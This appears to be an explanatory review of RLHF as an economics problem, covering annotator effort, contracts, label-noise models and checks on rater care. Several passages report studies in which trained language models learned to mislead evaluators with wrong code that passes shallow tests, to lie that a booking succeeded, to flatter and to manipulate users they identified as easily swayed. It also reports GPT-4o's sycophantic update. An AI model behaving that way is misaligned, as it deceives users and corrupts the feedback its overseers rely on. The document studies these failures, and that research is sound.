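# Human feedback as costly, strategic effort: how incentives shape what annotators and users tell AI systems

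## What does it mean to treat feedback as a costly, strategic choice?

Companies that build chatbots train them in two broad stages. First, a large language model (the system behind the chatbot) learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent, but it can also reproduce the insults and falsehoods in that text. Then people compare the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The dominant method for this second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A *rater* is anyone whose judgments are used in this training. Raters include *annotators*, whom a company pays to give judgments, and *users*, who use the product for their own purposes and may press a thumbs-up button while doing so.

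Judging an AI system's outputs takes time and attention, and an outsider cannot see how much of either a rater spent. Raters also have their own goals, such as finishing early, earning more, or sometimes getting a chatbot that talks the way they would like. Engineers have mostly taken raters' judgments as given, but a growing literature drawing on the economics of contracts and voting treats feedback as something raters decide how to give.

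### From judgments to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, annotators rank several answers to the same prompt by some criterion, such as harmlessness. Second, if several annotators ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings. Third, the developer uses the results to build a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. In the simplest and most common version of the first step, an annotator picks the better of two answers, and that pick is called a *preference label*.

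A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model connects labels to scores. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, if answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, since only the gap matters. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 4 gives about 98%.

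Training uses the formula in reverse. The developer starts with the labels and looks for the scores that make them most probable. If 100 raters compare A and B and 73 of them pick A, the best-fitting scores are about one point apart. Each label adds a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave the rater's choice. With the scores one point apart, a label for A adds about 0.31 to the total and a label for B adds about 1.31, so every vote for B pulls the two scores closer together, regardless of why the rater chose it.

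In the last step, the developer trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point, because the scores become unreliable when it does. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the labels, but it uses the same formula and labels. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that the formula is a binary logit, a standard tool economists use to analyse choices between two options. Economists would therefore recognise the statistics, but the assumption about where the data comes from would seem odd to them.

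### The honest draw

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that assumption explicitly. Each pair of answers has a true probability p that A is preferred to B, which one can think of as the share of the whole population that prefers A. The label is "A" with exactly probability p, as if a person picked at random had reported their preference faithfully. Liu and colleagues remark that developers have relied on this assumption widely and mostly unconsciously.

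The assumption allows raters to disagree, because p can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a label for the less popular answer doesn't count as a mistake. But it requires that raters always report what they prefer.

Such gaps are common in ordinary life. Behaviour need not reveal what a person wants, because habit, tiredness, circumstances and strategy also shape it. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, calls this the inversion problem. It gives the example of a smart pantry that infers that someone prefers Doritos because they eat them whenever they are available, even though the person would rather resist and eat something healthier. The chapter also cites evidence that doctors prescribe differently as the day wears on. A system that learned from those prescriptions would mistake the effects of fatigue for medical judgment. The same could happen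 with feedback from annotators, who also work long sessions.

Rawat concludes, as an economist would, that feedback is "elicited through a mechanism, not passively observed". Somebody chose the pay, the instructions and the buttons, and raters respond to all three.

### The rater's payoff

The economic alternative begins with what a rater stands to gain and lose:

payoff = value of pay − cost of effort + stake in the model.

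The first two terms come from Liu and colleagues' model of a paid annotator. The annotator chooses an *effort level*, η (eta), which is the share of items they judge with care, from 0 to 1. The cost of effort rises ever more steeply with η, so moving from 95% care to 96% is harder than an equal step lower down. Each extra dollar of pay adds a little less value for the annotator than the one before. This makes them dislike uncertain pay, which matters when pay depends on an imperfect check.

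Liu and colleagues leave out the third term, the annotator's stake in what the company builds, and assume that annotators care only about money and effort. Other work focuses on this stake. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers labelers with their own preferences about how the trained model behaves, who may misreport those preferences if doing so moves the model their way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) extends this concern to users and to red-teamers, the people who probe a system for faults. According to that paper, annotators become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their labels.

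With these terms in hand, one can separate several things that "bad feedback" tends to lump together.

An annotator who is paid a flat rate, has no interest in the model and still has 300 comparisons to do gains nothing from the effort of reading carefully, so she clicks quickly. Her labels are *careless*, though she means no harm. Liu and colleagues stress that they do not assume bad intentions; tiredness or lack of expertise can be enough to produce careless labels.

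A rater gives a *dishonest* label when she has read both answers, knows which she prefers, and reports the other one. Her motive is usually a stake in the outcome rather than a wish to save effort. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to favour his party may mark down an answer he can see is fair. Pay can have the same effect. An annotator who earns a bonus for matching a supervisor's choice has reason to report the supervisor's preference instead of her own. Liu and colleagues contrast their careless annotators with the annotators in Hao and Duan's 2024 model, who deliberately skew their reports to pull the combined result towards their own interests.

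Users can also stay silent. A user who spots an error in an answer could press thumbs-down and explain the problem, but if the effort outweighs what she expects to gain, she closes the window and leaves no label.

Finally, some systems learn from what users do without asking them anything, and a user who knows this may *stage* her behaviour. For example, she might skip a song she likes because playing it would fill her recommendations with similar songs for a week. She gives up the song to send the signal. Her skip is a poor guide to what she would do unobserved because she aimed it partly at the system, but it is not a false report, since nobody asked her for one.

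A developer who cannot distinguish random answers, shared bias and missing feedback is likely to choose the wrong remedy. Collecting more labels costs money but helps average out random answers. It does not correct a bias that many raters share, and it may not reach the people who give no feedback.

### Two models of effort

To say anything precise about carelessness, one needs a rule that links effort to labels. Liu and colleagues use a simple one. On each item the annotator is in one of two modes. With probability η she judges with care, and her label follows the true probability p. Otherwise she flips a coin. The chance that she labels A as better is therefore

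η × p + (1 − η) × ½.

If η is 1, this is the honest draw, and if η is 0, her labels carry no information. If p is 73% and η is 0.5, she picks A about 62% of the time.

A companion paper offers this model alongside a second one. In the variant that Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe, effort enters the Bradley-Terry formula itself and multiplies the gap between the scores:

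P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η(a − b))).

Effort here acts as what physicists call an inverse temperature, so less effort makes the annotator's choices more random. Full effort gives the ordinary formula. As effort falls, she behaves as if the two answers were closer in quality than they are, and at zero effort she cannot tell them apart.

The two versions agree at the extremes but can differ a good deal in between. The table, calculated from the formulas above, shows how often an annotator picks the better answer when her effort level is one half.

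| Score gap between the answers | Full effort | Two modes, η = ½ | Temperature, η = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a close call) | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 4 (a clear difference) | 98% | 74% | 88% |
| 8 (an obvious one) | over 99.9% | 75% | 98% |

The choice of model hardly matters on close calls, but it matters a lot when one answer is plainly better. The two-mode annotator guesses at random half the time, so she gets a quarter of even the easiest items wrong. The temperature annotator always skims, which is enough to get the easiest items right. Real annotators presumably include both kinds. A company that checks on annotators by slipping very easy items into their work will soon catch the one who guesses but may never notice the one who skims. Liu, Cai and colleagues treat both models as special cases of a more general one and do not choose between them.

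Both versions also make simplifying assumptions that probably make raters look better than they are. One is that η stays the same for every item. A person who is saving effort would more likely save it on the items that take the most effort to judge, such as a long answer with a subtle error. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models this possibility using the theory of rational inattention, in which people ration their attention before they choose. A comparison can be hard because the two answers are nearly equal, or because a large difference between them takes effort to find, such as a wrong figure deep inside a confident paragraph. In both cases the labels come out near 50–50, so a reward model fitted to them will give the answer with the serious hidden error about the same score as the better one.

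The other simplification is treating a hurried rater's choice as a coin flip, which favours neither answer. Hurried people favour features that are quick to check, which *Attention Limited Reward Learning* lists as fluency, length, format and confidence. A rater who always picks the longer answer is using a *shortcut*, and her errors all favour longer answers.

### Paying for work that nobody can see

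To explain why an annotator would choose a low η, Liu and colleagues use the *principal-agent model*, the standard economic account of one party hiring another. The principal (here the company) first announces a *contract*, a rule that sets pay based on observed results. The agent (here the annotator) sees the contract and then decides how hard to work.

*Moral hazard* arises when an agent's action is costly to her and the principal cannot fully observe it. Suppose the owner of a holiday flat in another town pays a cleaner a fixed fee per visit. The cleaner knows that the owner never sees the cleaning, so even a good cleaner may skip the bathroom. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from adverse selection, where the principal cannot see what the agent is like before the work begins, such as whether the cleaner knows how to clean. Annotation has both problems,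 and the model of effort here concerns moral hazard.

A contract must meet two conditions to work. The *participation constraint* requires that the agent expect to do at least as well by accepting as by refusing. The cleaner will turn the job down if the fee is worth less to her than a free afternoon. *Incentive compatibility* requires that the behaviour the principal wants also be the agent's best choice under the contract. The owner might achieve this by paying a bonus whenever guests praise the cleanliness, if the bonus is large enough to make scrubbing worth the cleaner's effort.

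Some invented numbers show how a contract can meet the first condition and fail the second. Ignoring the annotator's dislike of risk, suppose a batch of labels is worth 30 × η dollars to the company, her effort costs her the equivalent of 25 × η² dollars, and she values her time off at $6. If the company could see η and write it into the contract, it would ask for η = 0.6, where a little more effort would cost as much as it was worth. That effort costs her $9, so the company has to pay her $15 to cover both the effort and the time off she gives up. It receives data worth $18 and keeps $3. Economists call this outcome the *first-best*.

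Now suppose that the company cannot see η and offers a flat 15 dollars. She accepts, sets η to zero, and keeps all 15, while the company gets feedback no more informative than coin flips. Asking her for η = 0.6 would not help, since complying would leave her 9 dollars worse off. The best the company can do while respecting both conditions, which economists call the *second-best*, requires pay that depends on some visible sign of care.

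In most jobs, the product gives some sign of the worker's effort. The owner of a flat, for example, can eventually inspect the work done on it. Preference labels reveal unusually little about effort, and Liu and colleagues stress two reasons. A single label doesn't show whether the annotator was careful, because a careful person may well prefer the less popular answer. The finished chatbot doesn't show this either, because the company has pooled her labels with those of many other annotators and often with machine-generated labels too. Liu, Cai and colleagues describe current practice as relying on an honour code or on cumbersome checks by experts. They quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 from the annotation platform Outlier and complained that people try to cheat the system. The complaint is unsurprising, but it is only one anecdote.

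### Annotators and users

Much of this picture changes when the rater is a user. The terms of the payoff are the same, but their sizes are not.

Annotators work under a commercial arrangement between a buyer and a data vendor. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing around $500,000 and lasting about six weeks, with labels delivered in weekly batches under detailed written instructions that the buyer and vendor have agreed on. The buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. Annotators do the work for pay, and it takes many hours of repetitive comparisons. Most have little stake in the result, although some may have political views or use the product at home.

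Users are not paid for their feedback. Lambert lists the usual ways they give it, which include a thumbs up or down on a single answer, a choice between two answers shown side by side, and, in the image generator Midjourney, the selection of one picture from several. In his example of a side-by-side choice, two ChatGPT answers are so similar in content that choosing between them provides little information. The user also has to read two answers after wanting only one. But unlike most annotators, users have a direct interest in how the system treats them in the future.

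That interest is a weaker motive than one might hope. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* recalls a classic result by the economist Bengt Holmström about teams that share their output. Each member bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only a share of the gain, so each puts in less effort than would be best for the group. By the same reasoning, a user who writes a careful correction does all the work but shares any improvement with millions of strangers. A system that adapts to the individual user is an exception, because the person who wrote the correction gets the benefit.

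A company can use contracts to motivate its annotators, and it needs to, because they have little other reason to care. It can write almost nothing into a contract with users, so it depends on whatever stake they already have. They may benefit from the model being good in general, or from it being good *for them*.

### Good by whose standard?

Describing feedback as careful or honest assumes some idea of what the right label would have been. Coyne argues that developers have at least three such ideas and seldom say which they are using.

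On the *extension* model, annotators stand in for the designers and should answer as the designers would. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted agreement with them below 75% against an annotator. On the *evidence* model, annotators help the designers learn either a fact (is this answer false?) or the views of a community (would most people find it offensive?). Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants here, because Anthropic let its workers interpret those two words for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. On the *authority* model, annotators speak for the public, and their choice carries weight because of who they are, as a jury's verdict does. Coyne thinks this requires the annotators to be a random or representative group and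 the designers to have agreed to be bound by the group's choice.

In the two-mode formula, what p describes depends on the annotator's role, though a coin flip is worthless in every role. If she stands in for the designers, p describes their judgment, and an honest report of her own contrary taste is a bad label. If she speaks for the public, that same report is what the company should want, and bending it towards the designers' view would be dishonest.

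The choice of role also determines which checks make sense. Comparing annotators with answers the designers wrote in advance suits extension. Comparing annotators with one another suits both extension and evidence about facts, since careful people should then agree. Where annotators represent a divided public, Coyne advises against both checks. Careful people will disagree, and a bonus for agreement would pay them to hide their disagreement.

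Vague instructions also make feedback harder to interpret. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a conscientious person could read this as a request to apply company policy, community standards or their own opinion. He suggests that such confusion may partly explain why annotators so often disagree in published RLHF work. If he is right, some of what looks like low effort in the data comes from people who worked hard but understood the task differently, and bonuses would not fix that.

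## What do careless labels do to the model trained on them?

The damage depends on how careless raters choose their labels. Random guesses weaken the signal that the reward model learns from but do not reverse it. If raters all use the same shortcut, their labels can reverse the signal, and further training then pushes the model in the wrong direction.

### Guessing at random

Take the two-mode annotator, who judges a share η of her items with care and flips a coin on the rest. Rearranging the formula for her labels gives

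observed rate = ½ + η(p − ½).

Here p is the rate at which careful raters prefer answer A, so p − ½ is their lean towards it. Carelessness multiplies that lean by η. If p is 0.8 and η is 0.6, the lean shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18, and the developer sees A win 68% of the time instead of 80%. The reward model still scores A above B, but by less. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins, so it falls from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75.

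Careless labels shrink big reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. With η at 0.6, coin flips keep even a perfect answer from winning more than 80% of the time. A true gap of 4 shrinks to 1.3, and a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.57. In the reward model, the serious difference is only a little over twice the size of the mild one, instead of four times.

A smaller lean is also harder to tell from chance. The random error in an observed share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a lean η times as large needs roughly 1/η² times as many labels to stand out equally well. Suppose careful raters prefer A 55% of the time. About 400 careful labels would put the expected share two standard errors above one half, and at η = 0.6 it takes about 1,100. (For lopsided preferences the multiplier is somewhat larger.)

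Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reached the same rate by proof. They suppose that each label has a probability ε of being the reverse of the true one, and they show that the error of the trained model is at most of the order of

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n),

where n is the number of labels and d the number of adjustable parameters. A coin flip matches the careful label half the time, so an annotator with effort η reverses (1 − η)/2 of her labels, and 1 − 2ε is simply η. The proof covers a simplified class of models and a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that corrects for the reversals. The correction needs an estimate of ε. Without it, unlimited data would still give a score gap of 0.75 in the example above, with the right order and the wrong size.

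The table, calculated from these formulas, converts effort into the "noise rates" that experimenters report.

| Effort level η | Items judged by coin flip | Labels reversed | Labels needed, relative to full care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 10% | 1.6 times |
| 0.6 | 40% | 20% | 2.8 times |
| 0.4 | 60% | 30% | 6.3 times |
| 0.2 | 80% | 40% | 25 times |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 100 times |

### Experiments with spoiled labels

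*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports the best-known test. The researchers used T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and reply in a dialogue. Pairs of answers were labelled by a larger model, whose labels the researchers treated as correct. They corrupted between 5% and 50% of these labels, then trained T5-Large on the result with DPO. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the larger model preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

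Below 30% noise, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The curve may steepen because going from 40% to 45% noise quadruples the number of labels needed, as the last column of the table shows. The trained model still beat the untrained one at 45% noise, and training did harm only at 50%, where the labels are pure chance.

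Gao and colleagues also compared noise that reversed labels at random with noise that made mistakes more likely when the two answers were close in quality, as the temperature model of effort does. Both kinds did about the same harm at the same noise rate. So the choice between the two effort models may matter little for training, though it matters a lot for catching careless annotators. Liu and colleagues reprint Gao's graph to show why annotation quality matters, but they did not rerun the experiment.

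*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested the reward model itself by replacing a share of the training labels, corresponding directly to 1 − η, with arbitrary ones. On RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs where chance accuracy is 50%, the model scored 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% when a quarter were arbitrary, 75.7% when half were, and 53.2% when all were. By these figures, guessing on every second item would lower the reward model's accuracy by about nine percentage points.

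Accuracy may be the wrong thing to look at. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed up to half the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference labels, and trained two reward models on them, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The average score gap halved once 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Accuracy hardly moved at first, falling by 0.9 of a point when 10% of the labels were reversed. The dilution formula predicts this, because accuracy measures only whether the order is right, and random errors mostly leave the order unchanged. Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. After training on half-reversed labels, the model's picks were no better than a random draw, but the scores it gave them kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching those scores would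 have seen what looked like steady progress.

It is much harder to say how careless real annotators are. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that 19–37% of crowd workers' labels conflict with a trusted standard, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% noise in HH-RLHF. These rates only set an upper limit on random guessing, because careful people disagree too. Where they split 80–20, a fifth of their labels go against the majority. If coin-flipping caused all of the 39%, annotators would have taken care over only 22% of items. The true share is almost certainly higher.

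Some labels may be unstable for reasons unrelated to effort. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. On one trial in five, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as their pick. They noticed 9% of these swaps. When they missed one, their explanation was as long as usual and took as much time to write, so they had not rushed those trials more than others. Someone who skimmed everything would produce the same pattern, though, so the experiment doesn't rule out carelessness. If people's preferences between two unfamiliar texts are this weak, paying them to read more closely will have a limited effect.

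### When careless raters all do the same thing

Now suppose that an annotator who isn't paying attention picks the longer answer instead of flipping a coin. Let p be the rate at which careful raters choose the longer answer, and make it 30%, because the longer one is padded. With η at 0.6, the observed rate is

η × p + (1 − η) × 1 = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.58.

Careful raters reject the padded answer by a wide margin, and the reward model learns to prefer it.

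Collecting more labels makes this worse. With 100 labels, the shorter answer would still get a majority by chance about one time in twenty. With 10,000 it almost never would, so the developer gets a very precise estimate of 58% and becomes more confident in the wrong ranking.

The reversal happens whenever η falls below 1 / (2(1 − p)). In the example that threshold is about 0.71, so shortcuts on 29% of items are enough. Fewer shortcuts are needed when careful raters are more evenly split. If they choose the longer answer 45% of the time, shortcuts on a little over 9% of items are enough, but if they choose it only 10% of the time, it takes more than 44%.

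A reward model also generalises from its labels by learning which features of an answer tend to win. If raters save effort by picking the longer answer, the model learns to reward length, even on prompts where no rater took that shortcut. It helps to use data in which the shortcut cannot decide the label, such as a smaller number of careful judgments or pairs of answers of equal length.

One of Wu's results makes the two kinds of carelessness harder to distinguish. The correlation between an answer's length and the reward model's score was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 when Wu reversed half the labels at random. Labels reversed this way contain no preference for length or anything else, so it seems that a reward model can drift towards a surface feature even when the labels give it nothing to learn from.

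### Effort that varies from item to item

Both calculations used the same η for every item. If η is lower on items that are hard to judge, even unbiased random labels can reverse a ranking.

Suppose annotators find friendliness easy to judge and take care over 90% of the pairs that differ mainly in friendliness. Checking facts is tedious, so they take care over only 30% of the pairs that differ mainly in accuracy. Careful labels would produce a score gap of 1.39 for an accuracy advantage and 1 for a friendliness advantage. If annotators label the remaining pairs at random, the gaps shrink to 0.36 for accuracy and 0.89 for friendliness. The reward model then scores a new pair in which one answer is more accurate and the other is friendlier. If its scores add up across features, careful labels would have put the accurate answer ahead by 0.39, but the diluted labels put the friendly one ahead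 by 0.53. This reversal occurs even if no annotator uses a shortcut such as picking the friendlier answer, and collecting more labels in the same way would not correct it.

There is fairly good evidence that noise is uneven. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes higher disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts, though this could reflect difficulty as well as laziness. Wu tested the effect of concentrated errors by reversing all the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, and separately on the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. This shows that a single overall noise rate can miss most of the problem, although the experiment exaggerates what tired annotators would do, since reversing every close label is much harsher than guessing.

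A developer who knew where annotators get careless could correct for it. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trained models on labels whose chance of reversal depended on the item. Ordinary DPO deteriorated quickly, while a method that estimated each item's chance of reversal held up. The method recovered the pattern of errors well, but the researchers knew that pattern, and real annotators' errors may be harder to estimate.

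### Answers that slip past a quick check

In all of these experiments, raters compare a fixed set of answers, but during reinforcement learning the answers change. The model produces many answers, training favours the ones that score well, and some of those score well because a quick check misses their errors.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. For their programming experiment, they first watched people check code, and these people wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this habit in training, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests available. After training, ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. The students could write and run tests, and they earned $9 for a confident correct verdict.

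After the training, the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were barely more correct. The students accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The wrong programs now tended to pass every test the students thought to write, and had more tangled code that was harder to read.

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so slacking doesn't explain the rise. Effort mattered earlier, during training, when the reward copied a low-effort way of checking code and the model learned to pass that check. The time-limited students judged only the finished model, and their judgments weren't part of the reward.

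In a second experiment, on reading comprehension, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Here too RLHF made wrong answers more convincing. With a reward model that Wen and colleagues trained on public votes from the website Chatbot Arena, people's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the reward model never saw the passage. The model in training saw only the beginning of it, which in 86–88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. Both models therefore had little chance of learning what made an answer correct and could learn only what made it sound correct.

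When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original run, accuracy had stayed at about 50%. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. They also found that about 30% of the programming problems exceeded the length limit, so the programming result may be inflated as well.

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*. They argue that cutting texts short is common practice outside the richest laboratories, and that withholding the passage imitates a person who has no time to read it. The second point is fair, since a judge who never opens the passage reasonably represents a rater at η = 0 on the part of the task that matters, but this is an extreme case. When Chandna and colleagues cut the texts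 again while keeping the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so even the extreme case doesn't reliably produce the effect. We can now learn little from the reading experiment about what happens with annotators who do read.

### Raters who like the wrong answer

Raters who pay careful attention can still favour a bad answer because they enjoy it. The usual example is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth. Earlier researchers found that answers matching a user's views are more likely to be preferred in existing preference data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) objects that the evidence linking this to trained models' behaviour is mostly observational and doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. The paper offers a mathematical account, which *Rater State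 Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises. Roughly, if the starting model's answers that endorse the user's view score higher on average than its other answers, training will make endorsement more common. The condition doesn't depend on why raters favour agreement, because a hurried rater who takes agreement as a sign of quality and an attentive one who likes being agreed with produce the same labels.

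User feedback raises a further difficulty because a chatbot usually has some information about the person who will rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users who wanted to return to a harmful habit gave a thumbs-up for encouragement, and the model began encouraging them within a few rounds of training. In another, users marked the model down when it admitted that an error had stopped it from completing a booking, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

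The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like setting "gameable", so that they rewarded harmful encouragement, while the other 98% gave sound feedback. The model picked up cues from the users' background, encouraged the 2%, and behaved well with everyone else. The same share of bad labels scattered at random would be negligible, but this feedback was uneven, with all the bad labels in conversations that the model could recognise. That also makes the damage hard to find, and scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't change in the 2% case. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training set. Filtering out conversations that another AI model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model then replaced lying with subtle attempts to talk the user out of the trip.

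Williams and colleagues list several reasons why users might reward bad answers: they like validation, they feel the benefit now and the harm later, they cannot see what the system did, or they want to corrupt the system. Saving effort plays almost no part. The booking case comes closest to an effort problem, since a user who checked with the airline would discover the lie, but the simulated user has to rate the answer before any check is possible. The users were language models, so the experiment shows how such feedback affects a trained model, but not how many real people give it.

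In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made the model strikingly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

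The checks before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that people pressed the buttons carelessly. They may well have reported accurately that they liked the answer, and the mistake was to treat this as a measure of whether the answer was good for them. More careful ratings of the same kind would have had the same bias. It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the episode, though, because the update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI published no test of each one alone.

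## How can a company tell whether an annotator took care?

Many paid annotators would produce better labels if they took more care, but a company first has to detect that care. This is difficult because honest people disagree and because the company pools each annotator's labels with those of many others.

Liu and colleagues illustrate honest disagreement with two answers to the question "What is the history of the bed?" Both run from simple ancient platforms through medieval canopies to the adjustable bed, and a conscientious reader could choose either. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two public datasets in which several annotators had labelled each pair of answers. On about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them saw more than a slight difference. Carelessness probably explains some of this,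 but disagreement is so common that a single unpopular label is very weak evidence that an annotator was careless.

A company can learn even less from the finished model. Suppose one annotator supplies 1% of the labels and guesses on all of them. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, making a quarter of the labels arbitrary lowered the reward model's accuracy by 3.9 points. At that rate, her guessing would lower accuracy by about 0.16 of a point, too little to notice, let alone trace back to her.

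The company therefore has to check the labels themselves. It can compare them with an expert's, ask the annotator the same question twice, or plant questions whose answers it already knows. (It can also compare annotators with one another, which raises problems of its own that a later section takes up.)

### Comparing her with an expert

An expert labels some of the annotator's items independently, and the company counts how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues show that the expected agreement rate is

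(1 + cη) / 2.

If careful annotators prefer answer A on an item at rate p and experts prefer it at rate q, then c for that item is 4(p − ½)(q − ½). The c in the formula is the average over all items. An item's c is close to 1 when both groups almost always prefer the same answer, zero when either group splits evenly, and negative when they lean in opposite directions. So c depends on both how clear-cut the items are and how far experts and annotators share preferences.

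If both groups split 80–20 in favour of the same answer, c is 0.36. A perfectly careful annotator then agrees with the expert only 68% of the time, while someone who always guesses agrees 50% of the time. If both groups split 60–40, the careful annotator agrees 52% of the time, which is almost indistinguishable from guessing.

The company can also learn only the product of c and η from the agreement rate. A rate of 74% means cη is 0.48. The annotator might have taken care with every item if c was 0.48, or with 60% of them if c was 0.8. The company can't tell which unless it already knows c.

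Real agreement figures leave the same ambiguity. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house experts and a second group of annotators compared 209 pairs of answers, with "same quality" as a third option. The two groups agreed on 70% of pairs and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, so in most disagreements one group saw a difference and the other didn't. The second group may have been careless, or the answers may have been close.

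Liu and colleagues examined how many items an expert would have to check. They consider a company that wants annotators to take full care on, say, 95% of items and penalises anyone who does so on fewer than 80%. The company could clear a careless annotator or penalise a careful one. They calculated a lower limit on the combined probability of these mistakes for four preference datasets. In three of them, the expert has to check about 100 to 500 items per annotator to bring that limit down to a reasonable level. The fourth requires far fewer checks because one answer is clearly better in most of its pairs.

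Those figures are a best case, because the calculation assumes the checker knows exactly how careful people would split on every item, which no expert does. The range is also rough, because Liu and colleagues estimated the splits from reward models and from quality ratings, some of them by GPT-4. Even so, if an annotator labels 1,000 items a week, the company would need to check a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling, but would then need a way to check the experts.

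### Asking her twice

Disagreement between people stops mattering if the company compares an annotator only with herself. It slips some items into her work a second time and counts how often she repeats her label. Liu and colleagues propose this *self-consistency* check for preference labels, and in their model the expected rate is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

Here δ (delta) is the share of carefully judged items on which an annotator's second label is a coin flip. A coin flip matches the first label half the time, so a fully careful annotator contradicts herself on δ/2 of the items. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator is consistent on 95% of items, one with an η of 0.8 on 86%, and one who only guesses on 50%.

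This is the expert formula with 1 − δ in place of c, so the check with the larger of those two numbers is more informative. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small and set it at 0.02 in their main simulations of pay. When they simulated the check itself with several values of δ, it beat even the best-case expert over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when most items were close calls.

Recent evidence suggests that δ could be much larger. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". If they took full care both times, 68% consistency implies a δ of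 0.64. Then 1 − δ is 0.36, which equals c for items that split 80–20, so the advantage over the expert disappears.

Ten people are too few to be conclusive. Some of them may have been careless, and a switch to "about the same" on their return counted as a change. A shorter gap would presumably raise consistency, but an annotator who sees the item again after twenty minutes may recognise it and repeat her answer from memory without rereading it.

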